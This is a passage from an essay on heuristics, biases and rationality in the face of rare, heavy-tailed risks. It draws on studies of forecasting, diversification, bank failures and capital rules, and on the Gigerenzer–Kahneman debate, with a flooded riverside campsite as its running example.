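It would matter much more in an outbreak that doubled weekly. Suppose cases have risen from 100 to 200 and will be 400 next week. The original rule predicts 200. With a = 0.44, the value that worked best on earlier flu seasons, the forecast is 244, and with a = 1 it is 300. A forecaster who expected the doubling to continue would correctly predict 400, but if cases then stayed at 400, her next forecast would be 800, twice the true number. The flu test can't show which of these rules is safest in a new epidemic, because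 its average covers more than 400 weeks and gives a quiet week in July as much weight as the first week of an outbreak.

### Investments with too little data

Dividing money equally among investments requires no forecast. The standard alternative is to estimate each investment's average return, how much that return varies and how it moves with every other investment's return, then calculate the mix with the best balance of return and risk. For 25 investments, this means estimating 25 averages, 25 variances and 300 correlations.

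In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested 14 models for dividing money among investments on seven sets of real data. None was consistently better than equal division on any of three measures: return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the risky one, and the amount of trading required. They calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform equal division with 25 investments, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) report in *Taking uncertainty seriously* that Harry Markowitz, who developed the standard method, divided his own retirement savings equally.

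Even if the market never changed, the estimates would be too noisy to use. Take-the-best benefits from the same bias–variance trade-off. Equal division gives no special protection when investments fall together. Someone who divides her money equally among four share funds and one bond fund has 80 percent of it in shares. If shares lose half their value and the bonds hold steady, she loses 40 percent of her money. The rule doesn't determine which funds she should include or how much she should keep out of the market.

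### Cues that lose their reliability

In *Testing the Ecological Rationality of Base Rate Neglect*, Todd and Goodie ask when ignoring base rates does little harm. They use an example from Gigerenzer in which nobody has seen a crocodile in a river for years, but one attacked somebody there yesterday. A parent who lets a child swim there because attacks have been rare is using a base rate that may no longer apply.

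They simulated lifetimes of 10,000 predictions about which of two events would follow a cue. At fixed intervals of 10 to 5,000 events, the program set the base rate of the events or the accuracy of the cue to a new random value. This produced 36 environments. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| Environments | Bayesian rule using both | Cue only | Base rate only |
|---|---|---|---|
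| All 36 | 73% | 66% | 66% |
| Base rates change at least ten times as often | 74% | 72% | 59% |
| Cue accuracy changes at least ten times as often | 74% | 59% | 72% |

Ignoring base rates lowered performance by only two percentage points when base rates changed much faster than the cue's accuracy, but by 15 points when the cue's accuracy changed much faster than base rates. Todd and Goodie think fast-changing base rates are the more common situation in nature. For example, rain is more frequent in some months than in others, but dark clouds signal rain all year. They expect cues to be less stable in social life, especially where people have a reason to deceive one another.

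The simulation drew base rates evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so most of the events it covered were not rare. When a danger is rare, as with the Blue taxis, someone who always believes a sign that is right 80 percent of the time will raise more false alarms than true ones. Always believing the sign could still be sensible if the danger is a crocodile, but not if it is something less harmful. The simulation left out this difference because Todd and Goodie counted every mistake equally.

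A person may also be unsure how far to trust any of her cues. *Free Energy Heuristics* derives a point at which she should stop looking for more. Each new cue adds less information about the world than the one before, and it commits her more firmly to a view of how reliable her evidence is. The theory includes a penalty for this commitment, and she should stop when the penalty for another cue exceeds the value of its information. In one set of calculations with 30 cues, she should use all of them when she is fairly sure of their reliability, but only five when she is very unsure.

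The result depends on whether that commitment really is a disadvantage. Alex Bogdan, who derived it, says it would disappear if the reasoner simply maximised expected utility. In a version with yes-or-no cues, stopping after exactly one cue was best in only 40 of 1,875 combinations of settings. Bogdan tested the theory on language models, not people. Longer written reasoning lowered their accuracy by about 17 percentage points on deeply uncertain questions but not on matched questions with definite answers, though the two weakest models showed no such drop.

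### Predicting which banks would fail

Aikman and colleagues tried a short list of questions on large banks before the financial crisis. Their data covered 116 banks in 25 countries, of which 42 failed or needed a major rescue between 2007 and 2009. The questions use figures from the end of 2006:

1. Is the bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, less than 4.1 percent of its assets? If so, it gets a red flag.
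2. Is its stock-market value less than 16.8 percent of its assets, after weighting them by risk? If so, it gets a red flag.
3. Has it borrowed less than about $177 billion from other institutions and the markets? If so, it gets a green flag.
4. Are its loans more than 1.4 times its deposits? If so, it gets a red flag, and otherwise a green one.

The Swiss bank UBS got a red flag at the first question because its capital was only 1.7 percent, although its other figures looked healthy. It later needed a rescue. The American bank Wachovia passed the first two questions and got a green flag at the last, but its risky mortgages brought it down.

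The tree flagged 82 percent of the banks that failed and 50 percent of those that survived. The first question alone flagged 74 percent of the failed banks and 35 percent of the survivors. If a missed failure and a false alarm count equally, it did better than the whole tree. These results come from the same banks the researchers used to set the thresholds. They also built trees from a random 70 percent of the banks and tested them on the rest. In that test, the trees and a standard regression did about equally well.

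Even the second test used banks from a single crisis. Katsikopoulos and colleagues distinguish between testing a rule on new cases from the same population and testing it on cases from a different one, such as future cases, which is harder. Google Flu Trends faced the harder kind of test when swine flu arrived, but the studies covered here did not test the bank tree that way. The tree's first cue, the capital ratio, might weaken, since it was a poorer guide for American banks, which already had to keep it above a legal minimum. Supervisors can check and explain a tree more easily than a regression, and on this evidence it is about as accurate, but the next crisis could involve different weaknesses.

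### Bank capital and heavy tails

Regulators also have to decide how much capital a bank needs. Under Basel I, an older international rule, a bank held £8 of capital for every £100 it lent to companies, however risky they were. Later rules let banks use their own estimates of how many borrowers would default. The aim was for losses to exceed capital only once in 1,000 years.

Aikman and colleagues compared the two approaches by reshuffling ten-year blocks of corporate default rates from 1920 to 2011 into long artificial histories. Their simplified version of the newer approach used the average default rate of the previous five years. Under that version, losses on a typical set of loans exceeded capital about once in 100 years, ten times as often as intended, while under the fixed rule they never did.

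The model failed because, after five calm years, its data no longer included the last crisis. The required capital then fell, just as people buy less flood insurance when they haven't seen a flood for some time. The model did worse as the tail of the losses became heavier, even when their average and variance stayed the same.

The fixed rule had an advantage in this comparison because the model required only two thirds as much capital on average. The researchers therefore adjusted another simple rule, which set a fixed charge for each credit rating, until it required the same average capital as the model. This rule still did better than the model. But the fixed £8 was far too little for the riskiest loans, where losses exceeded capital in 30 percent of years, compared with 6 percent under the model.

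The researchers also tested a combination, in which the estimated default rate could not fall below half its historical average. Losses on all but the riskiest loans then never exceeded capital, and the banks generally needed less capital than under the fixed rules. Using about 20 years of data instead of five also brought failures down to the intended rate, but estimates based on a longer record adapt more slowly if the economy really has changed.

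The simulation left out how banks respond to the rules. If every loan requires the same capital, a bank has a reason to make riskier loans that pay more interest. The artificial histories also contained no year worse than the worst since 1920.

### Remedies for people who neglect rare dangers

Better methods help experts, but households and officials have to act on the results. One inexpensive way to help them is to state the risk over a longer period. A flood with a 1 percent chance each year has a 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26 percent chance of happening at least once in 30 years, about the length of a mortgage. People who dismiss a 1 percent risk may take a 26 percent risk seriously. In the experiments in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, people bought more insurance when they saw the risk over a longer period, and the effect lasted when they chose repeatedly and saw the results.

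Stating a risk over a longer period can also make poor-value insurance look attractive. The same flood has a 95 percent chance of happening within 300 years, but that figure doesn't help someone buying a house. An honest leaflet would also give the premiums over the same period as the risk, so that a homeowner compares a 26 percent chance of a flood in 30 years with €15,000 in premiums, rather than with the €500 paid each year.

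*Simulated experience* lets people watch many possible outcomes instead of reading a probability. In 2011 Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer reported that even people without statistical training gave accurate answers to well-known probability problems after seeing simulated results one at a time. Rare disasters are harder to learn about this way. Most of Ungeheuer and Weber's participants misjudged how two stocks moved in extreme years even after seeing 100 years of returns. People could also learn to neglect the danger from a short simulation, since a single 30-year run of the flood example has a 74 percent chance of showing no flood. Showing 100 households for 30 years each would be better. On average, 74 would have no flood, 22 would have one and 4 would have more than one. Building a realistic simulation takes time and money, and it can include only the disasters its designers have thought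 of.

A *safety margin* is extra capacity beyond what the best estimate requires. It protects people even if they have misjudged the danger, and the minimum in the bank simulations is good evidence that it can work. The drawback is that money or space sits unused in most years. How much protection a larger margin adds depends on the tail. For the two companies whose accidents cost €10 million on average, raising a reserve from €50 million to €100 million cuts the chance of a loss exceeding it by a factor of about 150 if losses are exponential, but by a factor of less than three if they follow the Pareto distribution. People facing heavy-tailed losses therefore can't rely on doubling whatever was enough before.

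An *action trigger* is a decision made in advance to do a particular thing when a particular sign appears. An official might agree to close schools when a city reaches 500 infections, before anyone has to argue about whether infections will slow. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that". They found that these plans helped people reach their goals, but the goals were mostly everyday ones, so the evidence for disasters is indirect.

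The main drawback of a trigger is false alarms, which will be more common in ordinary times than in a crisis. More than a third of the banks in Aikman and colleagues' data failed. Suppose a regulator used the same tree on 1,000 banks in a year when only 10 would fail. If its error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 8 of those 10 and 495 healthy banks. Only one red flag in 61 would be correct. A flag might justify a closer inspection, but it would be a very poor reason to close a bank.

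*Compulsory insurance* doesn't depend on people noticing the risk or remembering the last disaster. In the United States, owners with federally backed mortgages in mapped high-risk flood zones must buy flood insurance. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, estimated in 2006 that 75 to 80 percent of them complied, while only about half of all single-family homes in those zones were insured against floods. People with and without mortgages differ in other ways, so the requirement may not explain the whole gap. A mandate takes money from people who would rather spend it on something else or can hardly afford the premium. Charging everyone the same price regardless of risk encourages building on flood plains. Compulsory insurance also can't protect anyone if a single disaster ruins the insurer.

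### A house beside a river

A family plans to live beside a river for 30 years. Each year there is a 1 percent chance of a flood that would do €120,000 of damage to the building and destroy €30,000 of belongings on the ground floor. The family has €40,000 in savings. Insurance for the building costs €1,800 a year but doesn't cover belongings.

The average flood damage to the building is €1,200 a year, so the insurance costs €600 a year more than it pays out on average. It is still worth buying if an uninsured flood would be at least as bad for the family as losing €180,000, which is 100 years of premiums. That is plausible for people who would lose all their savings, borrow another €80,000 and perhaps have to sell the house. A landlord with 50 houses in different valleys could reasonably go without. The insurance would also pay for itself on average if the true chance of a flood were above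 1.5 percent a year. The family should also check that the insurer covers many regions and could pay if the whole valley flooded.

The belongings need a different remedy. The family can carry them upstairs when the river is high. This takes a day's work, worth €200, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 200/30,000, or about 0.7 percent. Two readings on the local river gauge could serve as the trigger.

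| | River reaches 4 metres | River reaches 4.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 2 a year | 1 every two years |
| Share of floods that give an alarm in time | 90% | 80% |
| Chance that an alarm means a flood | 0.45% | 1.6% |
| Average cost of responding | €400 a year | €100 a year |
| Average loss prevented | €270 a year | €240 a year |

The lower trigger catches more floods, but the family would lose €130 a year on average by using it. The higher trigger saves €140 a year, so the family should buy the insurance and carry everything upstairs whenever the river reaches 4.5 metres. It can expect about 15 alarms in 30 years, with a 79 percent chance that all of them will be false. After ten false alarms, the family will probably want to stop responding, so it should write down the reason for the rule now and change the rule only if the gauge, the river or the value of the belongings changes.

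## Whether success in ordinary conditions makes a bias rational

A neighbour of the family by the river runs a campsite and has used a similar rule for 30 summers. At dusk she checks the water against a white line on the bridge. If it is below the line, her guests sleep in their tents, and if it is above, she moves them to the village hall. The field has never flooded on a night when she let them stay. Then a landslide blocks a side valley upstream, and a lake forms behind it. One evening in July the river is unusually low because the landslide is holding water back, so the guests stay in their tents. That night the lake breaks through, and the water reaches them.

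Thirty years of success are a good reason to trust a rule, but did they make it rational to trust the line that evening? Three claims bear on this, and writers often slide from one to another:

- *Artefact:* some apparent biases come from odd tests, and people reason well when the test is fair.
- *Usefulness:* a real bias can do more good than harm.
- *Rationality:* a person with a useful bias is rational to have it.

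Each claim needs its own evidence. The artefact and usefulness claims even conflict, since an error that exists only in the laboratory can't help anyone outside it. Haselton and colleagues classify the two separately. Take-the-best and the hiker who jumps at sticks both support the usefulness claim. The other two claims are more controversial.

### Overconfidence and the choice of questions

In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) makes a strong form of the artefact claim, arguing that most so-called errors in reasoning about probability don't violate probability theory. One of his examples is overconfidence. Experimenters ask people questions with two possible answers and have them rate their confidence, from 50 percent for a guess to 100 percent for certainty. People's average confidence is usually higher than their share of correct answers.

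*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) attributes overconfidence to the choice of questions. Suppose a cue correctly identifies the larger of two cities in 80 out of 100 pairs, and a woman who uses it knows this. Over all 100 pairs, she is 80 percent confident and 80 percent right. But a quiz-setter who likes hard questions might keep all 20 pairs in which the cue fails and only 20 of those in which it works. On these 40 pairs, she is still 80 percent confident but right only half the time.

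They tested this on 80 students in Konstanz, using two sets of questions. One set came from an earlier study and covered general knowledge, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The other asked which of two West German cities was larger, for every pair among 25 randomly chosen cities.

| Questions | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, selected | 52.9% | 66.7% |
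| City pairs, sampled at random | 71.7% | 70.8% |

The overconfidence disappeared with random sampling. The city questions were also easier, so the researchers picked out 50 that were as hard as the general-knowledge questions, and the overconfidence came back. This shows that the subject of cities wasn't responsible for the disappearance, although picking out hard questions is also a kind of selection. Neither warning students about overconfidence nor offering a prize reduced it. In a second experiment, people were overconfident by about 2 to 4 points on random city pairs and 14 to 16 points on the selected questions.

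Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that people can also be overconfident about questions drawn at random. In an experiment by Dale Griffin and Tversky, people judged which of two randomly chosen American states had the higher high-school graduation rate. They were about 66 percent confident but right only half the time. They probably relied on a general impression of each state that had little to do with graduation rates.

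The two results are compatible. Gigerenzer and colleagues expect accurate confidence only where people have learned how reliable their cues are, as German students have with German cities. If a cue merely looks reliable, choosing questions at random won't make confidence accurate. So the choice of questions explains much of the overconfidence in quizzes, but some overconfidence is real.

Accurate average confidence can also hide overconfidence in the answers people feel surest about. Even on the random city pairs, students who said they were certain were wrong about 9 percent of the time. Their average confidence was still accurate because they were too cautious when they felt less sure. Misplaced certainty does little harm in a quiz, but people take the fewest precautions against things they feel certain won't happen.

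The students also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly in each set of 50. On the general-knowledge questions they guessed about 25, which was about one too few, although their confidence in the individual answers implied 33. They knew roughly how often they got such questions wrong but didn't apply this when judging each answer. The campsite manager could likewise know that every rule sometimes fails and still feel sure about tonight. Nobody chose that July evening to trick her, but it was the kind of misleading case a quiz-setter would have chosen.

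### Percentages and counts of cases

The best-known evidence for the artefact claim concerns problems that call for Bayes's rule. Suppose 1 percent of women in a screening programme have breast cancer. The test detects 80 percent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8 percent

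*Natural frequencies* express the same information in counts of cases. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the other 990 women, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women with a positive result have cancer. The calculation is easier because the counts already include the base rate, so nobody has to multiply by it.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave students 15 problems of this kind. The students solved 16 percent of them when the information came as probabilities and 46 percent when it came as natural frequencies.

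Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002), in *Ending the Rationality Wars*, describe an even larger improvement. In 1978 researchers asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, if the test has a 5 percent false alarm rate. The right answer is about 2 percent. Only 18 percent of respondents gave it, while 45 percent said 95 percent. When the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby later rewrote the problem with counts of people and asked for the answer as a count, 76 percent of participants solved it.

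Later studies found less success. In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined 226 results from 35 articles. On average, about 4 percent of participants solved the problems when they were given probabilities, and about 24 percent did when they were given natural frequencies. Even with natural frequencies, then, about three in four got the wrong answer. Researchers usually require an exact or nearly exact figure, so some of those people may have come close enough for practical purposes.

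In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) denies having simply claimed that stating probabilities as frequencies makes all cognitive illusions disappear. The weaker claim, that the format causes part of the error, is well supported. But calling even that part an "artefact" is misleading, because doctors and insurers state risks as percentages every day. A patient who misunderstands a percentage has made a real mistake, even if a table of counts would have prevented it.

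### Axioms for small worlds

The remaining dispute is about norms. Suppose a bias is real and usually useful. By what standard should anyone call it rational?

Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, rejects the usual standard, which is obedience to the axioms of choice. One of these is *transitivity*: anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should also prefer tea to juice. Someone who instead prefers juice to tea might pay 10 cents to swap her tea for juice, 10 cents to swap the juice for coffee and 10 cents to swap the coffee for tea. She would then have her original drink and 30 cents less. His argument runs roughly as follows:

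1. The axioms apply only in a *small world*, where a person knows everything that could happen and what would follow from each of her actions.
2. Most important decisions lie outside small worlds. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms these are, said that they couldn't guide even a game of chess or the planning of a picnic.
3. There is hardly any evidence that breaking the axioms makes people poorer, less healthy or less happy.
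4. So outside small worlds, people should choose a method by how well it serves their goals in the environment they face.

The evidence for the third premise comes from a literature search by Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig. In more than 100 studies of intransitive preferences, they found nobody who, like the tea drinker, had repeatedly lost money. But researchers had seldom looked for harm. Of more than 1,000 articles on people who reverse their preferences, only four tested whether doing so harmed them. Gigerenzer himself warns that a lack of evidence for harm doesn't show that there is none. The first two premises are stronger, and they are enough to show that the axioms can't settle every case.

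On this argument, nobody can fault the manager for failing to list every possible flood and give each one a probability, but her rule is hard to defend too. Gigerenzer recommends a heuristic only for environments with certain features. Özgür Şimşek looked for such features in 51 real data sets. In half of them, for at least 90 percent of the comparisons, a rule like take-the-best makes the same choice as a linear model that weighs all the cues. Nobody can run that check on a valley that changed last month. Relying on the white line was ecologically rational before the landslide but not afterwards, and the manager couldn't tell the difference by looking at the line.

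### Judging a mechanism by its original problem

Cosmides and Tooby take the standard from evolutionary biology:

1. A process is rational if it is well designed for reaching a goal.
2. Natural selection shaped the mechanisms of human reasoning to solve problems that our ancestors faced again and again.
3. So the test of a mechanism is how well it solves its own problem with the information our ancestors had. Logic and probability theory have no special authority over it.

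Samuels and colleagues explain this with the anthropologist Dan Sperber's distinction between a mechanism's *proper domain*, the information that natural selection shaped it to process, and its *actual domain*, all the information that triggers it today. Human colour vision, for example, works well in daylight but badly in a car park lit by mercury lamps, and it would be odd to call the eye badly designed for that reason.

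The human mind plausibly evolved to learn from repeated experience which signs come before a flood, and the manager's mind did this well. But how well that learning worked doesn't settle whether 40 people should have slept in the field. Natural selection can also favour traits that don't benefit the individual. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014), in *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, give the example of a bee that dies when it stings but by doing so can help its genes survive in its sisters.

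### Credit for the design and credit for the person

Boudry and colleagues object to any step from a well-designed mechanism to a rational person. They call this step a *locus shift*, because it moves the credit from one place to another. Their argument has three parts:

1. Only someone who has aims and can act for reasons is rational or irrational in the full sense.
2. When a heuristic is an evolved adaptation, natural selection did the designing, and people who use the heuristic often don't know why it works.
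3. So its good design earns them no credit, and it doesn't excuse them if they misuse it.

People do not deserve credit for rationality just because they use a decision rule that works in ordinary conditions, any more than they deserve admiration for having an effective immune system. The rule is not defective if it fails when applied to rare, fast-growing or globally coupled risks, but people who rely on it for those risks should know better.

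Boudry and colleagues' main case is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a roulette number is due because it hasn't come up for a while. The psychologist Steven Pinker defended the habit behind it. After five days of rain a dry day may be due, so he thought such reasoning would rarely be a fallacy in a world without casinos. Boudry and colleagues reply that it is still a fallacy in a world with casinos. They would excuse someone who looks for a pattern in a strange machine that gives out black and white balls, but not an experienced gambler who has inspected the wheel, taken a course in statistics and still believes that his number is due.

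By the same reasoning, people aren't irrational when their errors really are artefacts of how a question was presented. When participants rated two statements about a woman as more probable together than one of them alone, many may have taken "probable" to mean "plausible", since the question came with a long description of her character. If so, they had a sensible reason for their answer, and we can defend it without appealing to evolution.

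Caution doesn't need an evolutionary defence either, because it doesn't require a false belief, as McKay and Efferson pointed out. But someone who avoids black cats out of a superstition that they bring bad luck is not being rational, even if a tendency to see such connections helped her ancestors.

The campsite manager is harder to judge than the gambler because she worked out her rule herself. She knows that heavy rain raises the river hours before it floods the field, so she deserves some credit for the 30 good years, more than a ballplayer deserves for a catching technique he can't describe. But she is also more open to criticism, because a person who knows why a rule works is better placed to notice when the reason no longer holds.

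Boudry and colleagues hold that people acting on automatic pilot are neither rational nor irrational. But a driver who drives through a new stop sign out of habit could have paid attention, and most people would blame her for not doing so. Likewise, if the manager glances at the line without thinking, that alone doesn't excuse her.

### Goals, and a dispute about words

The philosopher Andrea Polonioli accepts part of the adaptive case. In *Blame it on the Norm* (2013), he argues that a bias isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality, because people who break traditional norms can still be doing what serves them. In *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?* (2015), he agrees that researchers should judge people by their own goals, an approach he calls "adaptive rationality", using the term more broadly than Haselton and colleagues do. But he denies that people are rational by this standard,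 because they often fail to reach their goals. For instance, they misjudge their own abilities and are poor at catching liars.

The manager wanted to keep her guests safe and her campsite open. Suppose a more cautious rule would have meant 20 extra moves to the village hall every summer, at €200 each. Over 30 summers her own rule saved €120,000. If several guests drowned in July, her rule did far more harm than good over the whole period, judged by her own goals, even though its record looked excellent until that night. When rare losses are this large, a long run of success can't show that a bias is even useful, let alone rational.

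Samuels and colleagues think the two research programmes hardly disagree about how rational people are. They separately assess people's judgements and the mechanisms that produce them against several standards, including probability theory and accuracy in today's conditions. They argue that both sides accept, on each standard, that people often reason well and often reason badly. Gigerenzer's efforts to teach doctors natural frequencies are good evidence for this, because the teaching would be pointless if doctors already judged well. Both sides have sometimes overstated their views, mostly by leaving out words like "many" and "some".

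This argument is convincing about the experiments. Both sides could agree that the manager's rule worked for 30 years and failed in July. But Samuels and colleagues compare verdicts on judgements and mechanisms, which are different from a verdict on whether the manager herself is to blame.

Samuels and colleagues also identify some real disputes, one of which matters a great deal for catastrophes. Gigerenzer has argued that the probability of a single event has no meaning for a strict frequentist, who defines probability as the share of cases in some class. They reply that the right answer to a question about a single event would then be "Huh?" and not a number. Suppose a geologist tells the manager that her lake has a one in ten chance of bursting this summer. A strict frequentist could accept this only as a statement about lakes of a certain kind, and would have to ask whether hers is one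 of them. If the danger is truly new, there may be no such class to count.

### What the manager could have foreseen

Blame depends on what she knew or could have found out. The table compares three versions of the story. In all of them, she believes the field is as safe as in other years and lets the guests stay, and then the lake bursts.

| | Nobody knew about the lake | The river was low after a very wet week | She had read a warning |
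|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | No longer fits the valley | No longer fits the valley | No longer fits the valley |
| Her belief | False but well supported | False, with a sign against it | False and contrary to her evidence |
| Her decision | Reasonable | Doubtful | Wrong |
| The manager | Not at fault | Depends on her training | At fault |

The rule fails in the same way in every version, so its failure can't by itself show that she was irrational. In the first version she had the best evidence anyone had, so calling her irrational because the outcome was terrible would mean judging her by information nobody had.

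Suppose that in the third version a geologist wrote to her in May that one in ten such lakes had burst in its first summer, and that the river would give no warning. She could have moved the tents to a higher field at a cost of €4,000 in lost bookings. Under the formula for false alarms and misses, moving was worthwhile if a burst with guests in the lower field would be more than nine times as bad as a needless move, or worse than losing €36,000. It plainly would be, with 40 people asleep there. She was wrong to leave them there, and would have been just as wrong if the lake had not burst.

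She could still have been right to think that the water wouldn't come on any particular night, since the chance was only about one in 1,000. But she demanded too little safety before letting people sleep there. Accurate beliefs about the odds wouldn't have saved the guests unless she had also considered how many could die.

The middle version is the most difficult. Rain normally raises a river, so low water after a wet week means that something is holding the water back. Someone who had only memorised the rule would find the low river reassuring, while someone who understood the rule would find it strange and might have telephoned the county. It would be fair to expect that of a river warden, but perhaps not of a campsite manager. If the county already knew about the lake and hadn't told anyone, the county deserves most of the blame.

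Even in the first version, she could have foreseen that one of her rules would eventually fail, just as the students knew that they would get about half the questions wrong. She couldn't have known from this which night to fear, and closing the campsite because of it would have been absurd. But it was a good reason to take cheap precautions that work against many dangers, such as marking a path uphill and keeping a loud horn by the gate. If she had neglected those, she would be partly to blame for the deaths they could have prevented, but not for trusting the line.
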